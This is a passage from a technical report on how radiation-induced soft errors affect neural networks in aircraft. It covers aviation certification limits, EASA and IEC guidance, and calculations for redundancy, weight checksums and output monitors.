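The criticism matters less for methods that protect stored weights, because software can simulate memory flips well. The larger problem is that several of these studies use far too many flips, perhaps thousands or millions of times as many as an aircraft would encounter between reloads.

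The criticism is much stronger for faults in the arithmetic. DieHardNet is the clearest example, because it was trained and tested with realistic patterns and still showed a far smaller improvement in the beam than in its best injection test. A method tested only with single flips could fall even further short of its test results. ABFT should be less affected, because it compares totals, whichever values are wrong, but *ReaLM* tested it only in simulation.

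Researchers have tried a few other methods in neutron beams. *C-SMART* rewrites a neural network's program for an ordinary ARM microprocessor, and its developers report that it improves reliability by more than 26% and performance by more than 35%. *A Lightweight Mitigation Technique for Resource-constrained Devices Executing DNN Inference Models* (Gava, Hanneman and colleagues, 2023) studies a software method for small devices under neutron radiation. Both methods are for much simpler hardware than a GPU.

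Few neural networks on FPGAs have been both protected against radiation and tested in a beam. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* reviewed 47 papers, of which 15 discussed radiation and only five included any protection against it. Only one research team had combined triplicated circuits with regular repair of the FPGA's configuration, tested the result in a beam and published its failure rate.

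## How can a safety case for airborne machine learning account for soft errors?

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an airborne neural network, the argument has to cover how often a soft error could cause a dangerous output. Civil aviation has numerical limits for dangerous failures and a method for estimating radiation faults, but regulators are still working out how to apply such requirements to machine learning.

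### How rare a failure has to be

Certification sets limits on failure conditions, which are specific effects on the aircraft, such as an uncommanded nose-down movement. The worse the effect, the lower the average probability that regulators allow. Severity also determines a development assurance level, from A to E, which sets how thoroughly the developer has to specify, review and test the system. These are the usual values for large airliners:

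| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some extra work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D |
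| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The catastrophic limit comes from old accident statistics. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The limits for small aircraft are looser, and American guidance has allowed 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure in the simplest single-engine aeroplanes.

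A large airliner must also be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. If one wrong answer from a neural network could crash the aircraft, the network would need an independent backup even if upsets almost never happened.

The probabilities apply to random faults, which include soft errors. Engineers don't normally assign a probability to a software bug, because the same input triggers it every time, so they rely on the assurance level to keep bugs out instead. A neural network's learned mistakes resemble bugs because they are built into the weights, but nobody can find them by reading the code, so developers have to estimate their frequency from tests.

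### What EASA and the IEC ask of an applicant

EASA's *Single Event Effects (SEE) Caused by Atmospheric Radiation* (CM-AS-004, 2018) gives applicants a method for showing that the effects of radiation on their equipment are acceptable. It covers aeroplanes, helicopters, engines, propellers and auxiliary power units.

The IEC standard supplies much of the engineering detail. In a 2013 part on system design, IEC explains that radiation needs no separate safety method. Once engineers have worked out the fault rates, they can use them in the ordinary system safety assessment, which follows the industry guideline ARP4754. In outline, an applicant has to:

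1. identify the functions that a fault could affect and the severity of each failure
2. estimate how often particles disturb each component, from its cross-section and the neutron flux
3. separate soft faults, which leave no damage, from hard faults, which require a new part
4. work out how many faults get past the protections
5. add the remaining rates to the safety assessment and compare the totals with the limits.

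*Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis* (2018) provides a 39-page example of such an analysis. EUROCAE, a European body that writes avionics standards, produced the example with its American counterpart, SAE International.

Separating soft faults from hard ones can also save airlines money. Soft faults can lead an airline to remove a healthy unit for testing, and the IEC warns that unscheduled removals can have a major effect on operating costs.

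Certification against ionising radiation is less settled than certification against lightning and radio transmissions. *Comparative Analysis of the Aeronautical Certification Process* describes the rules for non-ionising radiation as mature and those for ionising radiation as still under discussion. Australian investigators at the ATSB pointed out in a safety issue, *Single event effect general risk to avionics*, that there had been no specific certification requirements for single-event effects. In 2021, EASA still described its recommendations as non-mandatory. But the limits in the table apply whatever the cause of a failure, so an applicant cannot leave radiation out.

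### Why the guidance leaves out solar storms

CM-AS-004 covers the normal radiation on a typical flight. EASA acknowledges in the memorandum that a solar flare could raise the level by a factor of 300 or more for some hours. It expects airlines to learn of high solar activity from space weather websites and keep their aircraft away from high latitudes.

Dyer and colleagues object that nobody can yet forecast these storms. An exercise for the warning system assumed a three-hour build-up, but the storm of November 2025 built up very quickly and delivered most of its radiation in the first two hours. Dyer and colleagues want avionics standards to include space weather, neutron-beam tests for safety-critical systems, and possibly radiation monitors on every aircraft. Concorde had to carry a monitor, and its crews had to act on the readings.

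EASA's approach is easier to defend when judged only by average upset rates. In the worst hour of the February 1956 storm, the 25-megabyte network from the earlier examples would have had 63 upsets at 40,000 feet near the pole, compared with 0.06 in a normal hour. One such hour every 50 years (about 438,000 hours) would raise the long-run average rate by only about 0.2%.

The average is misleading for systems that rely on redundancy, because the chance of two separate upsets at nearly the same time rises with the square of the upset rate. On the same figures, that one hour would produce about 2.5 times as many coincidences as all the normal hours in the 50 years combined. Over London, where the calculated flux was 18 times lower, it would add less than 1%. So for aircraft that fly near the poles, an analysis based on normal radiation can miss most of the risk that redundancy is supposed to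 control. Dyer and colleagues are right that advance notice cannot fill this gap, because nobody can currently provide it.

### What the machine-learning guidance requires

EASA's *Concept Paper* (Issue 02, March 2024) is the most detailed European guidance so far. It describes how EASA expects to approve machine learning but is not yet binding. Its main restriction is that EASA will initially accept only machine-learning components that contain no level A or B items. In airworthiness terms, their failures can be no worse than major.

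EASA also asks applicants to list the ways the component can fail and how the system would detect each one. Where the safety assessment needs numbers, applicants should use the measured performance to make a conservative estimate of how likely each failure is. EASA admits that connecting probabilities with machine learning in this way is challenging and needs further study.

This process can treat soft errors as another type of failure with its own means of detection, but ordinary performance tests do not measure them. Developers test a network on a computer that is working correctly, so an error rate of one in 1,000 images includes the network's learned mistakes but not those caused by flipped bits. The applicant has to estimate the effect of flipped bits separately and add it to the measured error rate.

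The safety case also depends on the target computer. If a developer moves an approved network to a new computer, EASA lets the developer keep the evidence about the data and most of the evidence about training, but all eleven objectives for implementing the network apply again. Repeating that work makes sense for radiation as well, because the same network can have very different upset rates on two chips.

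*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes the computer as a serious obstacle. Daedalean's aircraft-detection software needs 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each camera, a workload that would suit a GPU. But under European hardware guidance, applicants should have a component's manual and list of known defects, and for levels A and B they should also show that its unused functions cannot interfere with the rest. Daedalean could not get enough information from any maker of a sufficiently powerful GPU, even after signing confidentiality agreements.

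One AMD chip carries about 650 kilobytes of undisclosed microcode that controls functions including its power management and schedulers. A designer analyzing the effects of radiation may therefore not know which control memories exist or how well the maker has protected them. A beam test can measure the combined failure rate, but it cannot replace that knowledge if the design or software changes.

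Daedalean prefers FPGAs for these reasons. Its account is based on one company's experience, mostly from 2021, and some makers of embedded GPUs now publish safety documentation. Radiation can also corrupt the configuration of FPGAs that store it in SRAM.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

No major document specific to airborne machine learning had become a binding rule by early December 2026. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June (EASA, 2026) and took comments until 12 August. The new issue, which EASA still labels as proposed, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision.

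EASA opened the formal rulemaking in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal for general specifications on trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation.

SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025, when the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025). EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

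The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance favours starting with lower-risk uses and relying on industry standards. It also distinguishes networks that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue. This matters for soft errors because a checksum can detect errors in weights that never change, but a network that learns in flight has no fixed copy to compare against.

### The calculation for the 25-megabyte network

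Suppose that 1% of upsets in the network's unprotected SRAM lead to a dangerous output before the computer repairs the weight. The 1% is an assumption. The rate of dangerous outputs is then:

0.06 × 0.01 = 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

That is about one every 1,700 flight hours. The table shows how much the protections would have to reduce this rate for different values of the assumed share.

| Share of upsets that are dangerous | Dangerous outputs per hour | Reduction needed for 10⁻⁵ | For 10⁻⁷ | For 10⁻⁹ |
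|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 times | 600 times | 60,000 times |
| 1% | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 60 times | 6,000 times | 600,000 times |
| 50% | 0.03 | 3,000 times | 300,000 times | 30 million times |

Under EASA's initial restriction, the relevant limit for now is 10⁻⁵. This limit covers every cause of the failure condition, including broken parts. If the designer allots a tenth of it to soft errors, the reduction needed at 1% rises from a factor of 60 to a factor of 600.

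The share of upsets that are dangerous is by far the least certain term. The designer knows the number of bits exactly. A beam test can measure the cross-section to within about 10%, and past calculations of upset rates in normal conditions mostly matched flight measurements to within a factor of two. By contrast, the share of faults that change a network's answer ranged from about 0.1% to 1.6% for most image classifiers, but was about 51% for one set of images on which the networks had low confidence.

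Most of these studies also count failures per inference, which can understate the danger of a flipped weight. At 30 frames a second, a flip that causes a wrong output in only one frame in 100,000 would do so about once an hour, yet it would look harmless in almost any fault-injection test. A better test would replay long stretches of recorded flight with the fault in place and count the errors that matter to the aircraft, such as a runway position that is too far off, instead of any change in the top class.

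An error-correcting code with interleaving and hourly scrubbing would remove most of the risk from stored weights. The earlier estimate for two separate hits in one word, 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, is below even the limit for catastrophic failures.

The failure rate would then be the larger problem. He and colleagues estimated 9.5 failures per billion hours for the unprotected flip-flops in an accelerator running an object detector. At 460 times the sea-level flux, that is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The beam tests of vision transformers by Ahmadilivani and colleagues imply about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for low-confidence images. The close agreement is probably luck, because the chips and networks were different. But if either figure is roughly right, an accelerator with perfectly protected weights would still fail at about half the rate allowed by a 10⁻⁵ limit and about 40 to 50 times the rate allowed by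 a 10⁻⁷ limit.

### Three identical copies with a vote

Three copies of the network on separate chips, each with its own stored weights, can outvote a fault in one of them. The vote fails if two copies go wrong before the system repairs the first. If each copy produces dangerous outputs at a rate r, and the system restores all the weights at intervals of T hours, two copies go wrong in the same interval at a rate of about:

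3 × r² × T

With r at 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, the result depends heavily on the interval:

| Time between repairs | Rate at which two copies go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ten hours (once per flight) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| One minute | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| One second | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

So without repairs in flight, three unprotected copies would narrowly miss even the limit for major failures. The calculation overstates the risk from random flips, because two of them would rarely cause the same wrong answer, and the voter could usually detect that no two copies agreed. But it leaves out failures of anything the copies share, such as a power supply or the voter.

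Voting among identical copies of a network does not correct learned mistakes. If the network mistakes a wet road for a runway, all three copies will do so when given the same image, and the vote will not catch the error. EASA therefore asks applicants who duplicate a function to check that the errors of supposedly independent items are uncorrelated.

Designers can train three different networks instead, but these tend to fail on the same difficult images. If two networks each misread 1% of images independently, both will be wrong on 0.01%. If half of their mistakes coincide, both will be wrong on 0.5%, which is 50 times as many. Different networks also give slightly different answers even without a fault, so the voter has to tolerate small disagreements and will miss some upsets. Identical copies therefore protect better against radiation, while different networks protect better against learned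 mistakes, though less than they would if their mistakes were independent.

### Periodic weight checks

Regular checksums on the stored weights take little time. A computer that reads memory at 10 gigabytes a second can read 25 megabytes of weights in 2.5 milliseconds, so a check every second would take 0.25% of its reading time.

On a ten-hour flight with no checks, the network would have an average of 0.3 flipped bits at any moment. With a check and repair every second, the average falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁶, or 36,000 times less. For a system that the crew uses only briefly, reloading the weights shortly before use can provide much of this reduction. For example, a network that guides the landing would have 0.6 flipped bits on average after ten hours at cruising altitude, but at most 0.01 if the computer reloaded the weights ten minutes before touchdown.

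These checks shorten each fault but do not prevent it. A badly damaged weight can spoil up to 30 frames in the second between checks. That may be acceptable if the network only points out other aircraft to the pilot. It would be much harder to accept if the network moved the elevators directly, since spikes shorter than a second were enough to pitch Qantas Flight 72 nose-down.

Weight checks also miss faults in the arithmetic. Comparing several frames can filter out many brief faults, but faults in control registers may last longer. The computer can detect some of these by regularly processing a stored test image and comparing the result with the known answer.

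### A conventional monitor with a fallback

A monitor is a separate, conventionally written program that checks whether the network's output is plausible. It might compare the network's height estimate with a radio altimeter's reading, or reject a runway position that jumps 50 metres between frames. If the output fails the check, the system switches to a simpler controller, or alerts the pilot and stops using the network.

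The main advantage of the monitor is that it can catch errors regardless of their cause, whether an upset, a learned mistake or a camera fault. Engineers can also develop it to a high assurance level with established methods. EASA does not allow applicants to use such an arrangement to reduce the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component, but its guidance seems to allow a conventional monitor outside the component, in a system whose overall function is more critical.

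Designers often choose machine learning because no conventional program can do the job, which makes its output hard to check. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example. A monitor for such a system can rule out impossible answers, but it can't recognise every wrong one. A runway position that drifts five metres to one side might pass every check.

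If the monitor misses 1% of dangerous outputs, the example rate falls to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is below the limit for major failures. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour on its own, the monitor could miss no more than one dangerous output in 600,000. Showing this by testing would take about 1.8 million realistic dangerous outputs with no misses. A designer would therefore need to combine the monitor with other protections.

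The fallback must also be safe. It needs its own protected processor, so that a single upset doesn't disable both the network and its backup. It also needs a safe action to take. An aircraft can usually break off a landing and climb away, but this is a worse option when fuel is low. False alarms matter because each one triggers the fallback when the network is working correctly. If the monitor wrongly rejects the network once every 100 hours, the crew will see about 17 false alarms for each dangerous upset in the example.

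### Do ordinary model errors matter more?

A sceptic could argue that this effort is disproportionate, because neural networks make far more mistakes on their own than radiation causes. A network that processes 30 frames a second with 99% accuracy gets about 1,080 frames wrong every hour, while unprotected memory in the example causes a dangerous upset only once every 1,700 hours.

The comparison is less one-sided if the flipped weight stays in memory, where in the worst case it spoils every remaining frame. On a ten-hour flight, the error would last five hours on average, or 540,000 frames. Across a fleet, that is about 320 wrong frames per flight hour, nearly a third as many as the learned mistakes. Checking the weights every second reduces the rate to about 0.01. The sceptic is therefore right about a system that repairs its weights promptly, but not necessarily about one that loads them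 once before take-off.

Certification requires limits on both learned mistakes and hardware errors, so a developer must bound hardware errors even if learned mistakes are common. The two also need different evidence. Learned mistakes tend to cluster in recognisable conditions, such as low sun or snow, and a developer can restrict the system's use in those conditions. An upset can cause an error on an easy image in clear weather, so these restrictions don't prevent it.

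Soft errors are also much easier to measure than learned mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 hours, a developer needs about 300,000 flight hours without one. The neutron beam that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used delivers the equivalent neutron exposure in about nine minutes, although a real test would take longer because of computer crashes and the need for varied images. Testing to the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour would take about 14 hours of beam time. Testing to the catastrophic limit would take two months, so engineers would have to rely partly on analysis. No comparable test can speed up a network's encounters with unfamiliar runways and weather, so most of the work in a safety case will probably go into addressing learned mistakes.
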